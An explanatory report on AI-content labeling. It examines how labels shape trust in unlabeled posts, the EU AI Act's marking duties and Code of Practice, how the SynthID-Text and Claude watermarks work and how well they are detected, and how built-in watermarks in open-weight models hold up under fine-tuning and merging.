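These differences in instructions would make a spillover look larger in the image survey and smaller in the second headline experiment. They could explain much of the disagreement even if people react the same way to missing labels on text and images. They also make it hard to predict what happens on a real platform, where nobody tells users to look for false claims and companies have introduced labels with little explanation. Some focus group participants had never heard of AI labels, and the absence of a label can't reassure people who have never noticed one on other posts.

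## Can labels make people doubt unlabeled content instead?

An AI label also reminds people that fakes exist. Someone who scrolls past three posts marked "AI-generated" might decide that the platform is catching the fakes and stop worrying about unlabeled posts, or might decide that the feed is full of fakes and start to doubt the unlabeled posts too. If the second reaction is common, labels lower trust in unlabeled content, including genuine photographs and true reports.

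When labels become more common, readers can reasonably trust unlabeled posts either less or more, depending on what they think caused the increase. The labeled share of a feed is roughly the share of AI content multiplied by coverage, the fraction of AI content that is labeled. Suppose the labeled share rises from 3% to 15%. A reader who believes coverage was always 50% should conclude that AI content has grown from 6% of the feed to 30%, and that the AI share of unlabeled posts has risen from about 3% to 18%. A reader who believes AI content always made up 30% of the feed should conclude that coverage has improved from 10% to 50%, and that the AI share of unlabeled posts has fallen from 28% to 18%.

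### How the two reactions could cancel out

A mixture of these reactions could leave average trust unchanged, which is how *It Works When It Works* explains its near-zero total effect. But calibration can get worse even when average trust doesn't change.

Suppose 90% of unlabeled pictures are authentic and every viewer is 90% confident that each one is authentic, so their confidence matches the true rate. Labels then make half of the viewers 99% confident and the other half 81% confident. The average is still 90%, but one half is now too trusting and the other too suspicious. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the truth (1 for authentic, 0 for fake), so a higher score is worse. It rises from 0.090 to 0.098 for both halves.

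The two reactions could also affect different pictures. Suppose a feed contains equal numbers of real photographs and unlabeled fakes, and viewers accept 60% of the photographs and 20% of the fakes. Labels might reassure viewers about polished pictures, which fakes often are, and make them doubt grainy or odd ones, which real phone pictures often are. If they then accept 55% of the photographs and 25% of the fakes, they still accept 40% of all the pictures, so an experiment that measured only average trust would find no effect. But their sensitivity (d′) would have fallen from about 1.1 to 0.8.

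### General warnings and true content

The best evidence that reminders can spread doubt comes from general warnings, which don't single out any item. In the experiment by Clayton and colleagues, some participants read a message modeled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news before they saw any headlines. Among people who saw no fact-check tags, the message lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 and true headlines by 0.12 on a scale of 1 to 4, so it reduced belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones.

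Tags on particular headlines did not lower ratings of true headlines, which scored 0.03 to 0.06 higher when false ones carried tags, a difference that could be chance. The general warning also seemed not to lower these ratings when participants saw "Rated false" tags as well, with an estimated effect of about +0.02 instead of −0.12. Perhaps the tags focused people's suspicion on specific headlines. An AI label is similar to a tag because it also marks a specific item.

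A warning about deepfakes, realistic computer-generated videos of people saying things they never said, had larger effects. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments from 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real video and half saw a deepfake of it. About half of each group also saw a warning above the clip that computers could now convincingly fake such videos. The warning made people more suspicious of both videos but no better at spotting the fake. On a seven-point scale, it raised belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video.

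The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose. Among the 1,925 participants, the warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%. This doubt also misled some of them about Romney's record, and the share who said he had ever supported access to abortion was 14 percentage points lower with the warning.

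These effects probably overstate how much an AI label on one post changes how people judge other posts. The warning appeared directly above the only clip participants watched, so they could reasonably take it as a hint about that clip. This made it more like a mistaken AI label on a real video than a correct label on a different video.

Some warnings have made people more discerning. Grady College's *Warnings can alert consumers to ‘fake’ news* describes a study in which readers who were told that science misinformation exists were better at telling true articles from false ones. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reports that written information and interactive games improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. Practical instruction may work better than alarm, but the science warning helped even though it seems to have been little more than a reminder.

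### Do AI labels raise general concern?

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested whether one AI label makes people worry more about misinformation in general. In mid-2024, they showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. About half saw a version that ended with an AI icon and a sentence saying ChatGPT had generated the report. Unlike most studies of labels, this one drew its participants from a random sample of the population.

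The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It did not increase concern about misinformation in online news. The estimated change was −0.014 points, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.07 (calculated from the reported p-value), which rules out all but a small increase. Half of the participants had first read a short text about generative AI and its growing use in journalism, and that did not raise their concern either.

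This is good evidence that a single label doesn't cause a broad loss of trust. However, each participant read only one article, so the study could not measure whether a label on one article makes people doubt the next. Someone can also become warier of the next picture without becoming more worried about online news as a whole. A feed with dozens of labels a day may affect people differently from a single label.

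The experiments that included unlabeled items show little sign that labels make people doubt unlabeled content. In the German experiment, ratings of unlabeled real photographs rose. In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, labeling some headlines did not measurably lower ratings of the others. Labels that mark content as false may have a wider effect, as Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which misinformation labels also reduced trust in unrelated information.

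### The Replicant Effect

People may instead doubt the unlabeled items that look artificial. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) studied this in *AI-Mediated Communication* using Airbnb host profiles. People had written every profile, but the researchers told some participants otherwise. Participants rated their trust in each host from 0 to 100.

In the first of three experiments, 389 people rated ten host profiles. Some believed the hosts had written all of the profiles, and others believed an AI system had generated all of them. Average trust was 66.64 in both groups, so believing that AI had written every profile did not lower average trust.

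Participants in the second experiment learned that only some profiles were AI-generated, but not which ones. The more they suspected a profile of being AI-generated, the less they trusted its host. For profiles that earlier raters had found trustworthy, trust was 2.5 points lower for each additional point of suspicion on a six-point scale. Jakesch and colleagues named this distrust in mixed sets the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. The second experiment alone could not show whether suspicion lowered trust or the reverse, since people who already distrusted a host might have been quicker to suspect AI.

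The third experiment dealt with that problem by using 30 new profiles, half of which had struck earlier raters as AI-like and half as human-like. A control group believed that hosts had written everything. Three other groups believed they were seeing a mixture, and of these, one saw labels and one had to guess each profile's origin before rating it. The published regression implies these average trust ratings for the 208 participants:

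| | Control | Mixture, no labels | Mixture, labels | Mixture, guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-like profiles | 71.1 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 66.2 |
| Human-like profiles | 69.3 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 69.4 |

AI-like profiles went from slightly more trusted than human-like ones to less trusted in all three mixtures. Ratings of human-like profiles did not change significantly. An implied authenticity effect would predict a rise in these ratings, but the two-point rise in the labeled group could easily be chance. It also doesn't show how people respond to missing labels, because the human-like profiles in that group carried a notice reading "regular profile".

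Knowing that AI was present therefore lowered these participants' trust only in hosts whose writing looked machine-made. People are poor at judging whether AI wrote something, and *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) notes that they often rely on misleading signs such as wordiness and grammatical errors. The same paper reports that researchers have since found the Replicant Effect in chats, online dating and email. By revealing that a feed is mixed, partial labeling could make readers more suspicious of unlabeled people whose writing looks machine-made, while reassuring them about everyone else.

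### Suspicion without labels

Many people already doubt genuine content. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) used an article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site that publishes academics. The real photograph and its AI copy each appeared with or without a line stating the source. Participants then answered yes or no to whether the image was AI-generated.

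| Image | Said it was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, agency credit | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image, labeled | 51.6% |

Without a source line, participants could not tell the two pictures apart. The photographer's credit reduced mistaken suspicion of the real photograph by only about four percentage points, which could be chance with roughly 700 people in each group. Almost half of those who saw an explicit AI label still answered that the image was not AI-generated, so many people probably missed or forgot the source line. Participants could not answer "unsure", so some of the 47% who took the real photograph for AI were probably guessing.

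Newsletter demand differed by ten points between people who suspected the picture and people who trusted it, but average demand ranged only from 36.5% to 39.3% across the four groups. The averages were close because each group had a similar share of doubters. Adena and colleagues also used the random assignment of images and labels to test whether suspicion itself was the cause. They found evidence that suspicion lowered perceived quality, but their estimate was too imprecise to confirm that it lowered newsletter demand.

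Doubt can also spread from a labeled image to the unlabeled text in the same post. In one case, a person had written the text, and the AI label under the picture covered only the image. One participant who saw the label wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated."

Outside the laboratory, some reviewers suspect that AI wrote books that carry no AI label. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) used a language model to score 863 one- to three-star reviews for this suspicion. The reviews covered 78 Amazon bestsellers, none with a visible AI label. Overall, 4.4% of the reviews expressed suspicion, compared with 35.1% (13 of 37) for books about generative AI. Suspicion appeared in all eight categories, including gardening (5.7%).

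Some reviewers cited evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Dibia did not establish which books AI had helped to write, so some of the suspicion may be correct. The percentages describe prominent critical reviews, not readers in general. But they show that people can distrust unlabeled work even where nothing is labeled. A fall in trust after a platform introduces labels therefore wouldn't prove that the labels caused it.

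### The liar's dividend

Widespread doubt helps people who want to deny genuine evidence. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander on trial who responds to a video of an unlawful order by suggesting that somebody cloned the voice. The suggestion can help the defense even if the judges never accept it.

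*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, and some then saw a statement in which the politician falsely called the story fake. When the scandal was reported in writing, these false claims raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did, across party lines. They were largely ineffective against video, though the research was finished by late 2023, when convincing fake video was much harder to make. The false claims did not generally reduce trust in the media or consistently reduce belief in the scandal, so some people may have just wanted an excuse to keep supporting the politician.

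No experiment appears to have tested whether AI labels change the liar's dividend. In theory, labels should shrink it, because taking a missing label as a sign that a recording is real makes genuine evidence harder to deny, just as it makes unlabeled fakes more believable. Suppose 30% of recordings of politicians are fakes, so a denial starts with a 30% chance of being true. If labels catch 60% of the fakes, an unlabeled recording has only a 15% chance of being fake, and the denial is less plausible. If labels catch only 14% of the fakes, the coverage Indicator measured on Instagram, the chance is still 27%.

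Signing genuine recordings makes the unsigned ones less credible. If 30% of recordings are fakes and cameras sign 90% of the genuine ones, only 7 of every 37 unsigned recordings are genuine, or 19%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this problem and puts the credibility of an unsigned recording at 69% even with a strong detector. A politician could no longer plausibly deny a signed recording, but people could more easily dismiss a witness whose phone is too old to sign recordings.

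### What favors assurance or doubt

Researchers have not yet varied how often labels appear and measured both doubt and trust in unlabeled content. The Airbnb experiments suggest that people become doubtful only if they believe they are looking at a mix of AI and human content, and a handful of labels may be enough to make them believe this. Building trust in unlabeled content should take more labels, because a few scattered ones are weak evidence that anyone is checking the rest. Doubt may also fade as people become familiar with generative AI. In the British policy study, the label's effect on perceived accuracy was smaller among people who had first read about the technology.

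Placement affects what people think a notice covers. A warning at the top of a feed applies to everything below it, and Clayton's team found that it made people believe true headlines somewhat less. A label attached to one picture should cause less doubt about other posts, but readers may still think it covers the picture's caption or the article beside it.

Whether labels and warnings reassure people or make them more doubtful probably depends most on how suspicious they already are. Labels can reassure people who already doubt many genuine photographs, as in the German experiment and perhaps the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. The deepfake warning reached people in 2020, when few had seen a political deepfake, and gave many of them a new reason to doubt.

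Trust in the labeler should matter too, because a missing label reassures only readers who think the labeler would have caught a fake. Readers who consider the platform careless learn from its labels only that fakes are circulating. None of these experiments varied how reliable participants thought the labeler was, so this last condition is based only on reasoning.

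## Which AI systems have to mark their output, and which do?

Unless the creator discloses AI use, platforms usually recognize AI content by a mark from the generator. The share of AI output that generators mark therefore limits how much platforms can label automatically. If generators mark 80% of AI images and platforms label 60% of the marked ones, 48% of AI images get a label. Platforms could raise that to at most 80% by labeling every marked image.

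For years, most companies chose whether to mark their AI output. EU law has required marks since August 2, 2026, and a grace period for older systems ended on December 2.

### Two duties under EU law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers. Providers are companies and other bodies that develop AI systems and offer them under their own name. They must put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated or AI-manipulated images, audio, video and text, and give people a way to detect that mark.

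Deployers, the organizations and professionals who use AI systems, must add a visible or audible label to deepfakes and to some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The European Commission describes a deepfake as an AI image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how these duties work in practice. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. On the Commission's reading, the duties apply like this:

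| Item | Must the generator add a mark? | Must the user add a label? |
|---|---|---|
| A deepfake that a private person posts on social media | Yes | No |
| A deepfake of a celebrity in a company's advertisement | Yes | Yes |
| An AI-written article on a public issue, with no human review | Yes | Yes |
| The same article, after human review and with an editor responsible for it | Yes | No |
| A photograph after AI noise removal | No | No |
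| Source code | No | No |

The first row leaves the largest gap for people scrolling through a feed. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the European Commission says this covers people who spread deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. Someone who regularly earns money from their posts isn't exempt. An exempt person's deepfake should still have a mark, but viewers will see a label only if the platform reads that mark and shows one, which the Act does not require.

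Because edited text is exempt, a news article without a label could still be entirely AI-written. A reader can at most infer that somebody reviewed it and took responsibility for it, which may be more useful to know than whether AI drafted it.

Providers don't have to mark routine edits. The European Commission's examples include spellchecking, color correction, blurring faces, colorizing black-and-white pictures and translating text. Providers do have to mark summaries, face replacements, and the removal of people or objects when this changes a picture's meaning. Removing strangers from the background of a family photograph might or might not count as changing its meaning, so two companies could reasonably treat the same edit differently.

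The duty also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output there, but the Commission thinks incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough on its own. A company that doesn't offer its image generator in Europe would not normally fall under the Act just because a few of its pictures turned up in European feeds.

### When the duties began

Both duties started on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force on July 27 according to the law firm Cooley, gave providers until December 2 to begin marking output from systems that were on the market before August 2. The extension did not apply to deployers, who had to label deepfakes from August 2.

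The European Commission does not expect companies to mark content they generated before August 2. An AI picture from 2025 can therefore keep circulating without a mark, including as supposed evidence of a new event. For text on matters of public interest, however, the publication date counts, so an article that AI wrote in July needs a label if a company publishes it in September without editorial review.

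Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible, but it leaves the choice of method open. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, is more specific about what its signatories must do:

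- Images, audio, video and text in files that can hold metadata need both signed metadata and a watermark.
- Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, needs only a watermark, because metadata can't travel with text that someone copies and pastes.
- Very short text needs no mark. The threshold is 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words.
- Closed products that mainly give instructions, such as a car's navigation system, need only one kind of mark, provided that their output can't leave the product.

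The exemption for short text covers most headlines and comments, and many social media posts. The AI-written headlines in Altay and Gilardi's experiments would not have needed a mark. Even if every company followed the Code, a missing mark on a short post would give readers no reason to think a person wrote it.

The Code encourages providers to let users add a visible label, but it doesn't require generators to apply one. Providers can also choose to keep logs of text or digital fingerprints of images, which would let them recognize their own output after someone had removed its marks. These records can't replace the required marks.

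Signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable by February 2, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). They could, for example, use a shared detection service or put a public signpost in the content that points to the right detector.

### Who has signed

Signing the Code is voluntary. By November 18, 2026, the European Commission had listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the image company Black Forest Labs and the video company Synthesia.

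Amazon, Apple and xAI are missing from the list of companies that have signed as providers. The list also doesn't include Adobe, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, Runway and Stability AI, which are known for tools that make images, audio or video, or the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how much AI-generated content is covered. The provider list includes Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, which presumably generate far less content than OpenAI's users. A single popular image generator could matter more than dozens of the smaller signatories.

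Companies that haven't signed the Code may still mark their output, and they have the same legal duty as signatories to do so if they offer their systems in the EU. They have to show national authorities that their own methods are adequate, while signatories can point to the Code. Some companies that haven't signed are already working on marks. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple and ElevenLabs among the companies working with Google to promote trust across platforms, and Adobe co-founded C2PA.

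Signatures from the biggest companies should increase the overall share of AI content that is marked. They may do much less to increase the share of deceptive AI content that is marked, because people who want to deceive can still choose a generator that doesn't add marks.

### China and California

China has required companies to label AI content since September 1, 2025. Providers must put a hidden label in a file's metadata and add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead the public. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labeling it, and the provider must record the request. The Chinese rules therefore require a visible or audible label on some content when it is created, whereas EU law requires only a mark at that stage.

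California's rules took effect in the same week as the EU's, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The state's AI Transparency Act requires providers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The Act doesn't cover text, so a chatbot's written answers need a mark under EU law but not under California's.

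### How a text watermark works

A text watermark works through the model's choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it gives the possible next tokens different probabilities and picks one at random. SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind, replaces that pick with a small tournament, which Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe. It works like this:

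1. The model draws several candidates using its normal probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, it might draw "grey" and "overcast".
2. A secret key and the preceding words together determine a score for each candidate. The scores look random to anyone without the key.
3. The candidates compete in pairs, and the one with the higher score goes through. The winner of the last round becomes the next word.
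4. To check a text later, a detector with the same key recalculates the score of every word and takes the average. Watermarked text should have an unusually high average.

A simplified version shows why this need not change how often the model uses each word. Suppose there are only two candidates and one round, and each word's score is equally likely to be 0 or 1, with ties broken at random. Take a word that the model would normally choose with probability *p*. Both candidates will be that word with probability *p*², and it is then certain to win. Exactly one candidate will be that word with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and it then wins half the time. Its total chance of winning is:

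*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*

The word's probability, averaged over all possible scores, is exactly the same as it was without the watermark. SynthID-Text also has a stronger mode that changes these probabilities to make the watermark easier to detect.

Predictable text is hard to watermark, as the same example shows. Unwatermarked text has an average score of 0.5. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% chance, the two candidates will differ half the time, and the winner's average score rises to 0.625. Over 200 such choices, that rise is about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the average, so it would be easy to detect. But if one word has a 99% chance, the two candidates are nearly always the same, and the average rises only to 0.505. A detector would need more than 100,000 choices of that kind to get an equally clear signal.

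### Claude's watermark

Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024. OpenAI had also built a text watermark by then but decided not to release it. According to Nemecek and colleagues, one of OpenAI's concerns was that even a low error rate would lead to many false accusations at its scale.

The EU's new rules led Anthropic and OpenAI to start marking text. In *How Claude's text watermark works*, published on August 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text that users can't turn off. Anthropic applied it worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it by region, whereas OpenAI began marking text only in the EU.

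Some users objected strongly. According to Nemecek and colleagues, many complained that the watermark would make Claude's code worse, and the business press reported canceled subscriptions. A tool that supposedly removed the watermark received more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. People who don't intend to deceive anyone may therefore also look for tools that don't mark their output.

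Anthropic took longer to mark its older models. In early November, its support page still showed gaps for several of them. By early December, *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for all 19 models in its table, as far back as Claude Opus 3. But the watermark on six of the older models may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings, such as temperature, which controls how varied the model's word choices are. Someone could therefore produce unmarked text by accident or in order to deceive people.

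Even a reliable watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved in a text, not who wrote it. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Claude's translations also carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word, even though the Commission lists AI translation among the edits that need no mark. A platform that labeled all watermarked text "AI-generated" would put that label on a person's own essay if Claude had translated it.

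### How well does detection work?

Nemecek and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 questions three times. One answer had a watermark. The second had no watermark but used the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The third had no watermark and used a different seed, which showed how much two ordinary answers vary by chance. The models also attempted each of 364 programming problems ten times per condition.

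The watermark affected prose quality no more than changing the seed did, and its effect on code was small at most. Gemma's programs passed their tests 61.4% of the time without the watermark and 61.8% with it, while Llama's passed 63.8% of the time without it and 60.7% with it.

Detection was a bigger problem. The researchers set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked text. They also measured how well its scores separated watermarked and unwatermarked text across all settings, using AUROC, the chance that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unwatermarked one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

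| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Watermarked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| AUROC for full-length prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUROC for full-length code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The detector missed 61% of watermarked prose at 200 tokens, the length at which the Code begins to require a watermark. By the rule for missing labels, a negative result at that length should multiply the odds that the text came from the model by 0.61/0.99, or about 0.62. At 400 tokens, the multiplier is between 0.41 and 0.44. A reader who took a negative result as proof of human authorship would be badly overconfident, even if the world's only AI system watermarked everything it wrote.

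These figures may not apply to Claude or Gemini, because the test used small models, English prompts and a detector that averaged the scores. The public software also includes a trained detector, which might perform better. Companies can also use a stronger version of the watermark, although the researchers chose the setting they understood providers to be using.

Watermark detection on code was close to guessing because programs are short and leave few free choices. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's samples reached 200 tokens. Nemecek and colleagues believe the Act's duty to make output detectable covers code, so they see weak detection as a problem for providers. They add that outsiders can't tell whether deployed systems meet that duty. But the Commission's Guidelines put source code outside the marking duty.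 If that reading holds, providers break no rule when detection on code is poor. Poor detection on code also matters little for false trust online, because people are much more likely to misjudge a photograph or a news story than a computer program.

### Can outsiders check what companies mark?

Outsiders can fairly easily check whether a system marks its images, at least with signed metadata, by generating some pictures and inspecting the files. In 2025, before the EU duty applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used AI image systems and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. That result is a useful baseline, but it doesn't show how many systems comply now. The count also gives a little-known app as much weight as ChatGPT, so the share of images that were marked could have been much higher or lower than the share of systems that marked them.

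Text is harder to check because the watermark is invisible without the key. Nemecek and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can verify how well the deployed watermarks work. Providers haven't disclosed how strongly they apply them, or whether they switch them off when the model has few good words to choose from. A company could advertise that it watermarks all its text even if much of that text had no detectable signal.

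Outsiders also can't confirm some of the companies' privacy assurances. Anthropic states that its watermark can't identify a user. But a company could give each customer a different key and trace a text by finding the key that matched, and no external test could rule this out. Nemecek and colleagues don't claim that Anthropic does this. They want accredited auditors to inspect how companies manage their keys, and companies to disclose their settings and release matching samples with and without the watermark. They also call for a standard test and detectors that work across companies.

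Anthropic has since begun to close one of these gaps by offering its watermark detector in a private preview to eligible organizations, including independent researchers, news media and fact-checkers. Researchers need only access to Claude and the detector to measure how reliably detection works. They could generate thousands of texts of different lengths and on different subjects, edit some of them, and count how many the detector recognizes. They could also submit text that people wrote before Claude existed to measure how often the detector raises a false alarm. Measuring whether the watermark harms quality would still require unwatermarked text from the same model, which only Anthropic can supply.

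## Can marks be kept on output from open-weight models?

When OpenAI runs a model on its own servers, it also runs the software that adds the marks, and users receive only the finished text or picture. A developer that releases an open-weight model hands over the model, and whoever downloads it decides what software to run with it. Most marks depend on that software. SynthID-Text, for example, leaves the model as it is and changes only how the next word is picked from the model's probabilities. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can pick words in the ordinary way instead, as Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*.

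Signed metadata has the additional problem that a signature is good evidence only while the signing key stays secret, and it is hard to keep a key secret inside software that anyone can download. A person who extracted the key could sign other files in the developer's name. The *Code of Practice* therefore makes an exception to its rule on protecting signing keys for settings where they can't be protected. It gives the example of local deployment, where the model runs on a person's own machine.

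The alternative is to build a watermark into the weights, so that the model produces marked output whatever software runs it.

### How a mark gets into the weights

Many open image models, including Stable Diffusion, first generate a compressed version of a picture, which a component called a decoder then turns into pixels. A developer can train the decoder a little further so that every picture it produces contains a watermark. *AuthenLoRA* (2025), a paper on marking customized image models, lists this among the existing methods. A model can also learn a watermark from its training pictures. *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models* (2025) found that models reproduced the watermark in their own output even when only a small proportion of the images used for further training had one. This method is mainly for tracing which pictures somebody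 used to customize a model.

For text, the most common method is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The developer starts with a teacher model, whose output gets an ordinary watermark from the surrounding software. Suppose the teacher would normally choose "grey" and "overcast" with equal probability, but the watermark's secret key raises the probability of "grey" to 60% at this point in the sentence. The developer trains a student model to give "grey" a 60% probability without that software, and does the same across millions of words of text. The student then produces watermarked text without the key, and a detector with the key can still find the pattern.

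Developers can also edit the weights directly, which takes much less computing power. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) do this in *OpenStamp* by changing only the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next word. If *h* is the internal state, *U* is the original layer and Δ*W* is the change, the new scores are:

(*U* + Δ*W*)*h* = *Uh* + Δ*Wh*

The second term is the watermark, which has three parts. The first part rearranges the internal states so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. The second part uses the current passage's position to choose among several secret lists of favored words, and the third raises the scores of the words on the chosen list. Since passages with similar meanings tend to get the same list, the watermark can often survive a paraphrase. The detector found it in 91% of paraphrased passages from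 one model and 79% from another, while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked text.

To check a text, the developer compares how likely each word is under the marked and the original model, and averages the logarithm of the ratio:

score = average of log(*p*marked / *p*original)

A word whose probability rose from 20% to 25% adds 0.22 to the total before averaging, and one whose probability fell from 20% to 16% subtracts 0.22. The marked model chooses the favored words more often, so its text usually scores higher.

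To use this detector, a platform would have to run the model on every text it checks, so screening posts for output from dozens of open models would mean running dozens of models. The typical score of unmarked text also depends on where the text came from, so a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of news articles might wrongly flag a larger or smaller share of forum posts.

The developer also has to keep the original weights private, because anyone with both versions could compare them and work out the watermark. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used on a model whose original weights are already public. More generally, a built-in mark affects only the release that contains it, and developers can't recall unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

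### How long do built-in marks last?

People often change open-weight models before using them. They compress models to fit on cheaper hardware, fine-tune them (train them further, often for a particular task), or merge several by combining their weights. To show how common it is to share edited versions, Gloaguen and colleagues cite almost 200,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads. These changes may remove a built-in mark even if nobody meant to remove it, and the person who runs the model may not know it ever had one.

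The same researchers tested whether text watermarks survive these changes in a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They set the detector to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked text. The table gives approximate results for four methods, leaving out a fifth that needs a component most open models don't have.

| Change to the model | Share of its text detected as marked |
|---|---|
| None | 80–99% |
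| Compression | 75–100% |
| Even merge with an unmarked model | 15–70% |
| Extended fine-tuning on general web text | 10–30% |

Compression did little damage to the watermark, probably because it is designed to preserve a model's behavior. Merging and fine-tuning did much more. After extended fine-tuning, a negative result from the detector should lower the odds that the model wrote a text by only about 5 to 25%, so it is very weak evidence that the model didn't write it. Each figure is based on only 100 passages, but the differences between the rows are far too large to be due to chance.

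Newer methods do better, but fine-tuning can still weaken their marks. With the *OpenStamp* watermark, the detector found at least 99% of text from unmodified models at a 1% false-positive rate, and compression made almost no difference. Bakshi and colleagues then fine-tuned a marked model to follow instructions, a standard step in turning a raw model into a chatbot. Detection stayed at 100% for news-style text but fell to about 70% for answers to instructions. With two older methods, detection on the same answers fell to 30% and 9%. Many people use these models to answer instructions, so testing only news-style text would overstate how durable the marks are in use.

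Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the merging problem in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. At each training step, they temporarily blended the model with its unmarked original and trained it so that even the blend would produce watermarked text. With one common way of merging, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points over ordinary distillation, and by as much as 51 points. The training did not noticeably reduce text quality. More than 40,000 merged models are publicly available on Hugging Face, so the improvement could matter if developers adopt the method.

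Fine-tuning remains a serious problem. When Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned marked models for mathematics or German, detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% on text of that kind and 28–40% on other text. With the new method, merging two fine-tuned models that came from the same marked original recovered some of the loss, because both still had traces of the watermark.

More watermark training may help the mark survive later fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues gave GPT-2, a small, older model, more than 200 times the usual amount. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector still found over 90% of its text, compared with 66% after the usual amount of watermark training. After fine-tuning on general text, detection improved much less, from 73% to about 80%. This much training would be expensive for a large model, and none of these durability tests used a model with more than about eight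 billion parameters.

These percentages are all for text, but the clearest evidence that labels affect trust in unlabeled content comes from images. For images, *Robustness of Watermarking on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) similarly found that the built-in marks it tested withstood direct attempts to disguise a picture but were vulnerable to fine-tuning of the model. *AuthenLoRA* notes that users of open image models commonly fine-tune them to produce a particular style. The study of watermarked training pictures also found that someone trying to remove those marks could do so completely, although the marks held up well against ordinary image processing.

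### Who is responsible for an unmarked copy?

The EU's AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but it does not exempt them from the duty to mark. However, that duty applies to AI systems, such as an image generator with an interface, and the European Commission does not count a model by itself as a system. A developer that publishes only a file of weights therefore has no duty under Article 50 to mark what the model produces. On the Commission's reading, responsibility is divided like this:

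| Who | Must they ensure that output has a mark? | Must they label deepfakes? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that releases only model weights | No, but the Commission encourages it | No |
| A developer that releases a complete open-source image generator | Yes | Only if it also publishes deepfakes |
| A company that modifies an existing generator and offers it under its own name | Yes, for the new version | Only if it also publishes deepfakes |
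| A company that builds a generator for its own use and publishes deepfakes made with it | Yes | Yes |

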